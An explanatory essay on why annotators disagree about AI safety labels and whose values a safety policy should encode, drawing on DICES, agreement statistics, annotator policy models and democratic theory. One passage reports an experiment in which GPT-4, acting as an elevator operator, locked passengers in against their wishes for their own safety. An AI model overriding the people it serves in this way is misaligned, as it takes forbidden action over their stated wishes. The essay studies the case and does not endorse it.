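# Whose values should an AI safety policy encode when annotators disagree?

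## How annotators' judgments become a safety policy

An AI safety policy is a written statement of which outputs of an AI system are unsafe. Developers use these policies to label data and to train and test models. Some policies are stand-alone guidelines for the people who label data, while others are part of longer documents about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. No such document can list every reply a chatbot might give, so developers also need annotators (many papers call them raters) to read particular outputs and mark each one safe or unsafe. Annotators may be paid people or other AI models.

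Annotators often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces this to three sources: an annotator may misunderstand or misperform the task, the policy's wording may allow more than one reading, or annotators may differ about what is harmful. All three look the same in the data, where some people ticked "safe" and others ticked "unsafe". Developers then have to decide whose judgment the policy and the trained model will follow. They make that decision several times between drafting a policy and testing a model, sometimes without realizing it.

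### One reply on its way through the pipeline

In a hypothetical case, a user makes a hateful remark and the chatbot changes the subject without joining in or objecting. The developer shows the exchange to 100 annotators, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and asks whether the reply is safe. In group A, 30% call it unsafe, compared with 80% in group B.

| | Annotators | Call the reply unsafe | Call the reply safe |
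|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| Group B | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

These figures are made up, but the situation is real. In a set of human safety ratings, Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators had marked replies unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The developer's own experts had labelled those replies safe.

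The people who draft the policy make the first choice. Suppose they forbid replies that "express or encourage hatred". On a plain reading, a reply that changes the subject does neither. If they added "or let it pass unchallenged", the same reply would be a violation. Either wording favours one side of the dispute before any annotator has seen the exchange. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an unusually open account of who drafts its policy. Any employee may comment or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. The company also takes public feedback. It concedes that defining "helpful and safe" involves "inherently value-laden decision-making", which will still be needed as models become more capable.

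Next the developer turns the policy into instructions for annotators. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) separates the decision about which qualities of an output annotators should look at from the decision about who defines those qualities. It distinguishes two approaches to the second decision. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed definitions and asks annotators to apply them regardless of their own views, so a label that departs from the definitions counts as an error. Under a descriptive approach, the developer leaves the terms open and may want to study how annotators differ. Google's team for the LaMDA chatbot leaned towards the prescriptive approach. It derived its definition of safety from the company's AI Principles, though it still told annotators to use their common sense. Anthropic researchers who paid people to provoke harmful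 outputs took the descriptive approach and chose not to define "harmful".

If the guidelines class a change of subject as safe, group B's 24 labels on the invented reply are mistakes, and a manager might send those annotators for retraining. Under open instructions, the same labels are a finding about group B. Developers do not always decide whether to treat disagreement as error or as information. Kirk and colleagues point to an early OpenAI paper on summarisation that, on a single page, calls evaluation subjective and treats disagreement as noise. They also warn that open instructions are less democratic than they look, because the people whose judgment replaces detailed rules are often a small number of crowdworkers in the United States.

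The developer then chooses annotators to label individual examples. A developer who uses AI models instead of people still has to choose which models. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the replies. Replacing one model with another can therefore change many labels even if the policy stays the same.

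The developer usually wants to reduce these 100 labels to one, and the common way to do that is by majority vote. Here the result is "safe", by 55 to 45. The dataset then records only "safe", so people who use it later can't tell that the vote was close or that four-fifths of group B disagreed with the result.

That word can go to three places:

- **Training data.** The developer trains a model on replies labelled safe, and the model learns that changing the subject is an acceptable way to meet a hateful remark.
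- **A reward model.** This is a second model, trained on human preferences to score outputs, whose scores then serve to train the chatbot. It needs comparisons or ratings of replies, and a high score for the evasive reply will push the chatbot towards more like it.
- **A test set.** The developer checks a finished model against the stored labels, and a model that changes the subject passes.

If the same annotators and the same vote produce both the training labels and the test labels, the 45 objections are missing from both, so testing cannot detect their loss.

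Labels can also lead to changes in the policy's text. OpenAI says it may revise the Model Spec when an ambiguity allows different reasonable interpretations that lead to different behaviour. A developer who notices the 45 may rewrite the rule. Annotators' judgments can therefore become policy in two ways. They determine in practice what the existing words mean for a model, and they occasionally lead the developer to change those words. The developer can make such changes only if somebody has kept a record of the disagreement long enough to look at it.

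### The DICES dataset

Most datasets usually have only three to five annotators per item, which is too few to tell a real split from chance. If a developer drew three annotators at random from the hypothetical 100, the majority would rate the reply unsafe about 42% of the time and safe the rest.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google Research, aimed to collect enough ratings to show where annotators disagree. DICES stands for Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The dataset has two parts. For DICES-990, annotators in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. For DICES-350, 123 annotators, all in the United States, each rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed to balance age groups and racial or ethnic groups when recruiting these 123 annotators.

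The conversations are adversarial. People were instructed to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns, and the team then sampled about evenly from conversations previously labeled safe and unsafe. About 22% touch on race and 14% on politics. Agreement on such material is a poor guide to agreement on everyday requests for recipes or travel tips, but it is relevant to the cases that safety policies are written for.

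Annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. After a question on whether the conversation was legible, they answered 16 safety questions in five categories:

- eight on harmful content
- four on unfair bias
- one on misinformation
- one on political affiliation
- two on breaches of policy, such as raising polarising topics or endorsing brands

The possible answers were "no" (safe), "yes" (unsafe) and "unsure". The team then combined each annotator's answers into one overall rating, which was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no". A person who objected to a brand endorsement and a person who saw incitement to violence would therefore both give an "unsafe" rating, so agreement on the overall rating can hide disagreement about the reason. Although this rule strongly favours "unsafe", just over 60% of the ratings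 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

In one real conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 annotators called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and eight were unsure.

The 104 annotators are those who remained after Aroyo and colleagues chose to drop 19 of the original 123 for low-quality work, such as racing through the task or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who analysed both parts of the dataset together, describe an unusually high rate of disagreement with other annotators as another warning sign. They inspected each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone. This check is a safeguard because the filter will tend to flag conscientious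 people with unusual views along with careless ones, and a team that skipped it might remove both.

DICES-350 also has gold labels, which the developer's own safety experts assign and the developer treats as correct. One in-house expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five verified the result. These experts also define the guidelines that ordinary annotators follow. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. A developer who replaced the crowd's majority verdict with the experts' would therefore reclassify those 30% as unsafe without changing the wording of the policy. The experts are not always stricter than the crowd, as the replies that changed the subject show.

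### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement, raw agreement, is how often two annotators give the same answer. In the invented example, two people picked at random from the 100 agree exactly half the time. But raw agreement can mislead. If 95% of replies are harmless, two annotators who tick "safe" without reading will always agree.

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for such luck. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, give it as

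alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the amount that would arise if each annotator gave the same number of "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" answers but assigned them to conversations at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

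Agreement among DICES annotators is low. Prabhakaran and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha separately for men, women and each of three age groups in DICES-350, and every value was between 0.16 and 0.19. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, nobody should draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

On an average conversation in DICES-350, about 70% of annotators chose the most popular answer, but this is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce. If 70% pick the leading answer and most of the others pick the opposite one, two random annotators differ roughly 45% of the time. Given the overall mix of 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure, they would differ about 53% of the time by chance alone. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 0.15 (1 − 45/53), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

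How much weight the low alpha deserves is debatable. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that it may overcorrect when safe ratings outnumber unsafe ones two to one. They also note that researchers normally use it on small groups of annotators, which have far fewer pairs who could disagree, and that specialists do not agree on how to interpret it. Strictly applying the 0.67 threshold would rule out nearly any dataset on a contested subject, including some made by experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports a study in which three experts rated AI responses for safety and quality. Alpha was far below the threshold on every factor, and on boundaries and ethical disclaimers it was −0.203, worse than chance. The disagreement came from the experts' different clinical frameworks, so averaging in a few more experts would not remove it.

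Replacing human annotators with AI did not solve the problem either, at least in 2024. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human annotators on 20 datasets using Cohen's kappa, a related measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On DICES-350, a single human annotator agreed with the crowd's combined verdict with a kappa of 0.32, while GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, scored −0.22. This was partly because the models' safety training interfered with judging such material, and the result does not measure how current models perform.

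A low alpha also leaves the cause of the disagreement unknown. It can result from careless answers, a vague question, or two groups with consistent but opposing views. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from annotator error and poor task design.

### Three families of answer

Proposals for dealing with disagreement fall into three families. Aggregation uses a rule, such as majority vote, to turn many people's judgments into one result. Deliberation has people exchange reasons before they give their final judgments. Representation aims to select a group of participants that reflects the people the policy will affect.

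These families answer different questions, so a developer can combine them. For the evasive reply, representation concerns whether 70 people from group A and 30 from group B was the right mix to recruit. Deliberation might raise or lower the figure of 45 once the two groups had heard each other's reasons. Even then, the 100 people would probably not be unanimous, so the developer would still need an aggregation rule to turn their judgments into a label.

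## Finding out why annotators disagree

When 45 annotators choose "unsafe" and 55 choose "safe", a developer needs to know why they disagree before responding. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy.

An operational failure is a mistake in carrying out the task. Many safety datasets pair a user's message with a chatbot's reply but store only one label, so an annotator may mark a harmless reply unsafe because the message was vile. Quality control, such as clearer task instructions or better training, helps here. Policy ambiguity means the policy's wording allows more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a chatbot may quote a slur in a history lesson, and the remedy is to reword the ban. Value disagreement occurs when annotators understand both the task and the wording but still differ about what is harmful. Training and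 redrafting can't remove it, so someone has to decide whose values the policy will follow.

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If a manager retrains an annotator who already understood the task, the annotator may learn to keep her opinion to herself.

Policy ambiguity and value disagreement overlap in practice. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle in a constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The principle is vague, but nobody can make it precise without choosing whose idea of freedom or equality counts. The ban on replies that "express or encourage hatred" raises the same problem, because deciding whether a change of subject counts as encouragement means taking a side.

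Drafters sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislators find an ambiguous statute easier to pass because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. Broad wording also leaves room for cases that nobody foresaw. A vague clause in a safety policy may therefore reflect a disagreement about values that the drafters put off resolving, and annotators then face it when they judge individual replies.

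One way to tell whether annotators read a vague clause differently or hold different values is to write out the precise versions of the clause and ask them which they would want. Annotators who only read the clause differently should mostly be content with either version. If they prefer opposite versions, they disagree about values.

### What the instructions ask for

Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a rule, and descriptive ones, which ask for their own view.

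Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, so the developer has something to fix. Under descriptive instructions, there is no correct answer to check a label against, so a sincere opinion looks the same as a mistake. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the labels then neither capture the range of people's beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

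They also ran a small experiment in which they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition of hate speech.

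| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition made none. The posts that the control group disagreed about were not systematically different from those that divided the group giving personal views. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions. If so, a one-line principle in a safety policy will produce labels that appear to apply the policy but actually reflect the labellers' own opinions.

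The groups were small, with twenty people each, and 94% agreement shows only that annotators applied the same rule, which may still be a bad one. Guidelines also cannot cover everything. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021, and they still expect any guidelines to leave gaps that annotators must fill with personal judgment.

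### Judging a fact and judging a violation

The labels also depend on whether the developer asks annotators about a fact or about a rule violation. Suppose a policy forbids replies that leave a hateful remark unchallenged. The developer could ask annotators "Does the reply leave the remark unchallenged?" and count every "yes" as a violation, or could show them the policy and ask "Does the reply break this rule?" *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same one.

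The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each item under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present without seeing the code, and the researchers recorded a violation if any answer was "yes". In the rule condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

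Annotators reported more violations when answering factual questions. The share reporting a violation differed by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals where at least a fifth of the factual answers differed from the majority, 63% had significantly different results.

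Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because people who saw the code knew more about the setting. They had another group answer the factual questions after learning, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school, and the gap persisted. Whether people judged the violation before or after the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about complying with the code instead of breaking it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule, because a false accusation is more likely to hurt somebody than a wrong description is.

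This difference in labels affects the models trained on them. A model trained on the factual labels was less accurate at predicting people's verdicts about violations, and it tended to err by predicting violations where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data.

A developer who collects answers about content and then uses them to enforce a rule may therefore get a stricter policy than the same annotators would have enforced. The DICES dataset combined answers in a similar way, labeling a conversation unsafe if a single answer was "yes". That may have raised its share of unsafe ratings, though probably not by much. The DICES annotators knew they were judging safety, and the forum comments, the closest of the four settings to chat, showed one of the smaller gaps.

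Balagopalan and colleagues favour training on labels that record whether annotators think a rule was violated when the aim is to reproduce human judgment, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule. For a prohibition on, say, weapons instructions, a developer might reasonably not want annotators to give the benefit of the doubt. It could then keep asking them about the facts, as long as it does not describe their answers as what they consider a violation.

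### Discretion in reading rules

Even with a clear question, annotators have to interpret the rules. He et al. told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm humans or let them come to harm. Passengers then told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later interpreted "harm" differently under the same law and let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm.

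Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. In one of their examples, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. Under its three principles, the chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possibilities, while one who puts avoiding anxiety first may prefer a reply that tells the user to relax and get enough sleep. Both have read the principles correctly, but the principles aren't ranked, and an annotator's choice of reply doesn't record the ranking they used.

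*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises a scheme that sorts cases into three kinds. Under consensus, every relevant principle favours the same answer. Under conflict, at least two principles favour different answers. Under indifference, no principle settles the matter. The scheme helps diagnose why annotators disagree. An annotator who goes against a consensus among the principles has probably misread or ignored them, which points to an operational failure. When principles conflict, annotators disagree about how much weight each should get, so the disagreement usually involves values. When no principle settles the matter, disagreement shows a gap in the policy.

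Buyl and colleagues applied the scheme to two public sets of human preferences, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. They found that the principles often left the choice to the annotators, and that annotators frequently went against the principles even when the principles agreed. One weakness is that a person or model must first decide which answer each principle favours, which is itself an interpretation. An annotator who seems to go against agreed principles may have read them reasonably, but in a way the researchers did not expect.

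Courts limit judges' discretion through precedent, published reasons and appeals. Annotation usually has none of these, and a trained model can repeat an annotator's reading in millions of conversations. A study by He and colleagues tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They revised ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, and they told interpreters which method of interpretation to use, much as lawyers follow set principles for reading statutes. Both steps made verdicts significantly more consistent, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were better. A revision that gets everyone to read a rule the same way may settle a dispute about values without anyone noticing.

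### Inferring each annotator's rule

If annotators don't record how they reached a label, perhaps a developer can work it out from the labels themselves. Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models for this purpose. An Annotator Policy Model is a short, readable rule that predicts one annotator's labels. They build it in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, goes through BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and lists words and phrases that bear on safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
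2. **Mark each text.** Software compares each text with every concept and records the concept as present (1) or absent (0). An average text contains about ten.
3. **Fit a rule to each annotator.** One version adds up weights: score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is 1 or 0 and no weight w may be negative. A text counts as unsafe when its score is above zero. The other version is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "weaponry, or explosives, or substances together with ways of consuming drugs". Any one of them is enough to make a text unsafe.
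4. **Compare the rules.** The researchers look for conditions that one annotator's rule contains and another's lacks.

They tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances, the fitted rules matched their annotator's labels on 71–83% of the replies held back for testing. The paper's abstract puts accuracy above 80%, which is true for only three of the five models. Accuracy also overstates how well some of the rules work. For Qwen3-4B, the "or" list caught only 47% of the replies that the model labelled unsafe.

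Any two of these models conflict on only 10–20% of the replies, so a fitted rule can predict its own annotator's judgments less accurately than another annotator's judgments would. When two fitted rules differ, some of the difference may come from poor fitting rather than from disagreement between the annotators.

The method did better on a difference that the researchers had created themselves. They told GPT-4o to label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's fitted rule were all about drugs, and those only in Bob's were all about weapons. This was an easy case, because weapons and drugs were already on the list of concepts. Two annotators who differ about tone or intent would be harder to tell apart.

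The researchers also tested whether the concepts in a rule had influenced the annotator. They took replies that an annotator had labelled unsafe and had GPT-4o make small edits to remove those concepts, so that instructions for shipping a bomb became instructions for shipping a gift. If the annotator then labelled the edited reply safe, the concepts had probably influenced the original label. The annotator and the fitted rule gave the same label on most of the edited replies. Sometimes, instead of removing the concepts, GPT-4o left the text unchanged and added a note that it was fictional.

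### What the method found in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a rule to each human annotator in DICES-350. They added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". To find disagreements, they compared each person's rule with one fitted to the experts' gold labels. They report three patterns:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user was being harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so the researchers count this as an operational failure.
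- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject, as in the hypothetical case. The researchers count this as policy ambiguity, because the policy did not make clear whether that was enough.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can invite the user to continue. The researchers count this as ambiguity too.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennials considered this unsafe, while annotators from Generation X and older generations were more likely to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values but warn against predicting anyone's opinion from their age.

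The chatbot was changing the subject here too. When individuals objected, the researchers attributed the disagreement to ambiguity, but when an age group objected, they attributed it to a difference in values. Either explanation may be right, but the fitted rules cannot show which is. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which annotators disagree and about what, but not why. People sorted the disagreements into causes by reading the rules, and they could have sorted some differently. Even the annotators who seemed to be judging the user may have thought that a friendly answer to a hateful message was itself a problem.

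### Where the diagnosis can mislead

The list of concepts is also a choice, and a fitted rule can use only concepts on it. Language models generated most of the list and labeled each text with the concepts it contains. The researchers wanted the concepts to record plain facts and leave the interpretation to the annotators. But some concepts used for DICES, such as "model: kind and empathetic" and "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", require interpretation. If a language model labels a response as kind when annotators find it condescending, the fitted rule will misdescribe the annotators.

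Another limit is that a concept can make a text less safe but never safer. Oesterling and colleagues chose this deliberately, since people usually call a text unsafe for what it contains and don't call it safe because it mentions food. But annotators do make exceptions. Someone who accepts a slur in a history lesson is being more lenient because of the educational setting, and no weight can represent that. The "or" lists can partly capture these exceptions by naming only the combinations that the annotator objects to, such as a slur together with mockery. The same limit affects the researchers' proposal to add the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rule, which would include more groups' objections but never anyone's reasons for being more permissive.

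The gold labels are the most questionable part of the comparison. The researchers looked for conditions in an annotator's rule that were missing from the gold rule, so they found annotators who were stricter than the experts. But in most disagreements between the experts and the crowd's majority, the experts were stricter. Explaining those disagreements would require the reverse comparison, which looks for the experts' conditions that were missing from an annotator's rule.

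It is also unclear whether the experts followed one rule. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in which a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot said that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled the conversation unsafe, while 70 of 104 annotators called it safe. Yet in the examples that Oesterling and colleagues discuss, the experts accepted both avoiding the question and asking a follow-up. The experts may have drawn a finer distinction, but annotators can't fairly be blamed for missing it unless the policy states it.

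Experts and crowd annotators also gave different reasons. Both groups cited breaches of company policy about equally often, but largely for different conversations. The correlation between the groups was 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that experts know how to turn company policy into labels, while crowd annotators may know more about, for example, how sexist remarks affect the people they target. They argue that no one's data should be removed solely because they disagree with the experts.

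Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) support this with a broader argument in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They argue that discarding disagreement without justification is unfair to the people who dissent and bad for the system's accuracy, since dissenters may know something the majority does not. They add that each team should deal with the problem within its own task, because it has more control over how it handles disagreement there than over how that affects the finished model. Their argument covers only disagreement relevant to the task, so it gives no reason to keep a label from someone who judged the wrong message. But it puts the burden of proof on a developer who wants to call an unusual label a mistake.

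### Cheaper checks

A developer can often find the cause without fitting any rules. The simplest check is to show the same person the same reply again some time later, mixed in with others. Two people picked at random from the hypothetical 100 disagree half the time. If annotators also contradicted themselves half the time, the whole split could be noise. If nearly everyone repeats their answer, the split needs another explanation. This check can't catch a consistent misunderstanding, because an annotator who always judges the user's message instead of the reply will do so both times.

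Written reasons can reveal when annotators misapply the instructions. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, and could add comments. The instructions told them to focus on the image, but many comments were about the prompt. One reads, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Reading the comments was enough to find this mistake, whereas Oesterling and colleagues had to fit a rule to each DICES annotator to find the same kind of mistake.

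Annotators left comments on only 16.8% of the ratings, and a third of the annotators left none. Oesterling and colleagues object that written reasons add to the cost and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The second objection is a good reason not to treat a comment as a full explanation, but it matters less when the developer only wants to know which message an annotator was judging.

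A more structured option is to have annotators record which guideline they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotation projects normally lose this information, and proposes storing the guidelines with each label. If two people cite the same clause and reach opposite verdicts, the clause is probably ambiguous. If they cite different clauses, the policy may contain a conflict. Someone who can't name a clause may be going by personal opinion, or may have found a gap in the policy. The experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests that asking for reasons need not alter the verdicts, since asking people about the relevant features before or after the verdict did not significantly change it.

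Adjudication means that another person reviews the disagreement and settles the label. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 protocol by Weidinger and colleagues in which annotators justified their ratings in writing, and arbitrators reviewed the disagreements before deciding the final labels. An arbitrator can spot obvious mistakes quickly, but she may also settle differences of value according to her own views, and the dataset will show only a corrected label. To prevent this, she could record the cause of each disagreement separately from the verdict, and leave the verdict open when the cause is a difference of values.

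### Diagnosing the split among the 100 annotators

The checks can take little enough effort to use on every contested reply, for instance whenever at least a fifth of annotators dissent. The following example, with invented results, shows how a developer could apply them to the evasive reply.

1. **Fix the question.** The developer had asked only whether the reply was "safe", which some people may have taken as a request for their own opinion. It now shows all 100 the policy against replies that "express or encourage hatred" and asks whether the chatbot's reply breaks it. The split is still 45 to 55.
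2. **Look for mistakes on both sides.** The developer repeats the question a week later and asks which message each person was judging. Ten of the 45, eight from group A and two from group B, had been judging the user's remark. They change their answer to "safe". Nobody among the 55 has made a similar mistake. The objectors now number 35: 13 of the 70 people in group A (19%) and 22 of the 30 in group B (73%).
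3. **Find the clause.** Both sides cite the word "encourage". The 35 think that silence encourages hatred, and the 65 think that encouragement takes more than silence. The developer writes one version of the rule that forbids letting a hateful remark pass unchallenged and another that expressly permits a change of subject.
4. **Test both versions.** Nearly everyone agrees that the reply breaks the strict version and complies with the permissive one. The wording is now clear. If people had still disagreed about what either version meant, the developer would have had to redraft it.
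5. **Ask which version people want.** If most of the 100 had been content with either, the developer could have picked one and published it. Instead, nearly all of the 35 want the strict version and nearly all of the 65 want the permissive one.

At this point more training or redrafting won't help, because the annotators understand the rule and disagree about what it should be. Whoever makes the decision should see the figures for both groups, because the overall result of 65 to 35 doesn't show that 22 of the 30 people in group B still object after the developer has removed every mistake it could find.

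## Choosing who annotates

The developer in the example recruited 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and has not yet given a reason for that mix. In the labels as first collected, 30% of group A and 80% of group B called the evasive reply unsafe, or 45% overall. If the two groups counted equally, the figure would be 55%, and the majority verdict would change from safe to unsafe even though no one had changed their label. The overall share is 30% plus half of group B's share of the panel, so the majority verdict becomes unsafe once group B makes up more than 40% of the panel.

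Correcting mistakes first makes the result less sensitive to the panel's mix. After the ten people who had judged the wrong message changed their answers, 19% of group A and 73% of group B still objected. Equal weighting then gives 46%, and group B would have to make up about 57% of the panel to change the verdict. Some replies will still be close enough to the threshold for the mix to decide the verdict, and no statistical method can determine the right mix until the developer has specified whose judgment the panel should reflect.

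### Which population

A developer could have at least four populations in mind. Suppose group B consists of people who are often targets of hateful remarks. The shares below are invented, and the last column uses the original labels.

| Population | Group B's share | Call the reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of one country | 10% | 35% |
| Users of the chatbot | 30% | 45% |
| Everyone affected, including non-users | 50% | 55% |
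| People most exposed to the harm | 100% | 80% |

Users are a reasonable choice of annotators because they read the replies and put up with the refusals, but today's users are whoever the product happened to attract. Citizens of one country are easy to sample because they share laws and appear in a census, but a chatbot sold worldwide serves people in many countries. "Everyone affected" is the most inclusive group and the hardest to list. The people most exposed to a harm often know most about it, but a strict rule may also burden others, for example by blocking a history teacher's question about slurs.

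A developer that lets people vote on who annotates must still decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, or the problem of constituting the demos (the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision). The standard modern statement is Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Holding another vote to decide who may vote raises the same question about that vote, and so on without end.

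Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think this regress is less serious than it looks. They imagine a monarch who, just before being forced to resign, lays down fair voting rules and hands power to the people. Nobody voted for the rules, yet the people's later decisions under them are democratic. A decision can therefore be democratic without being democratic all the way down. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't spoil a public consultation merely by choosing the panel itself. (The monarch gave up power, of course, which developers rarely do.)

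Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that who should take part depends on what makes democracy worth having, and theorists differ about that. Likewise, a developer that consults people to learn about harm has a reason to ask those most exposed to it, but one that consults them because people should have a say over the rules they live under should ask its users.

Letting the existing panel decide who annotates would be a poor solution. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who hold the vote tend to resist extending it, since each new voter dilutes their own power. Middle-class men who gained the vote in Britain in 1832 disappointed the poor who had hoped for their help. A panel that is 70% group A might likewise see little reason to admit more members of group B.

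Three principles dominate the debate over who should get a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone a decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes everyone who must obey it, which for a chatbot roughly means its users. The affinity principle includes people who share a nation or culture, roughly the citizens of one country. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. On that view, a panel of users is a start but leaves out other people the chatbot affects. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, says that ideally nothing would limit who may vote, although there should be limits on what people may vote about.

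*Who Should Decide?* (2024) objects that being affected by a decision often gives a person no right to make it. In an example it takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but should have no part in it. Defenders of the all-affected principle answer that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. The chapter replies that this still leaves too many possibilities open. For example, a university department may reasonably let all its members choose a new colleague, or only a committee, or a committee with outside experts, and the best arrangement depends on what serves teaching and research. The chapter concludes that no general principle settles who should decide, and that the answer depends on the purpose of the activity and the local circumstances.

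*Defining the demos* (2012) makes another argument against the all-affected principle. It holds that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and some beings have interests without being agents. It suggests asking instead what a group can permissibly do to outsiders. A developer that accepted this could let users set the policy for most matters and put a fixed limit on harm to everyone else, but someone would still have to set that limit. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, mentions that proxies could represent those who can't take part, such as future generations. Young children who talk to chatbots are in a similar position.

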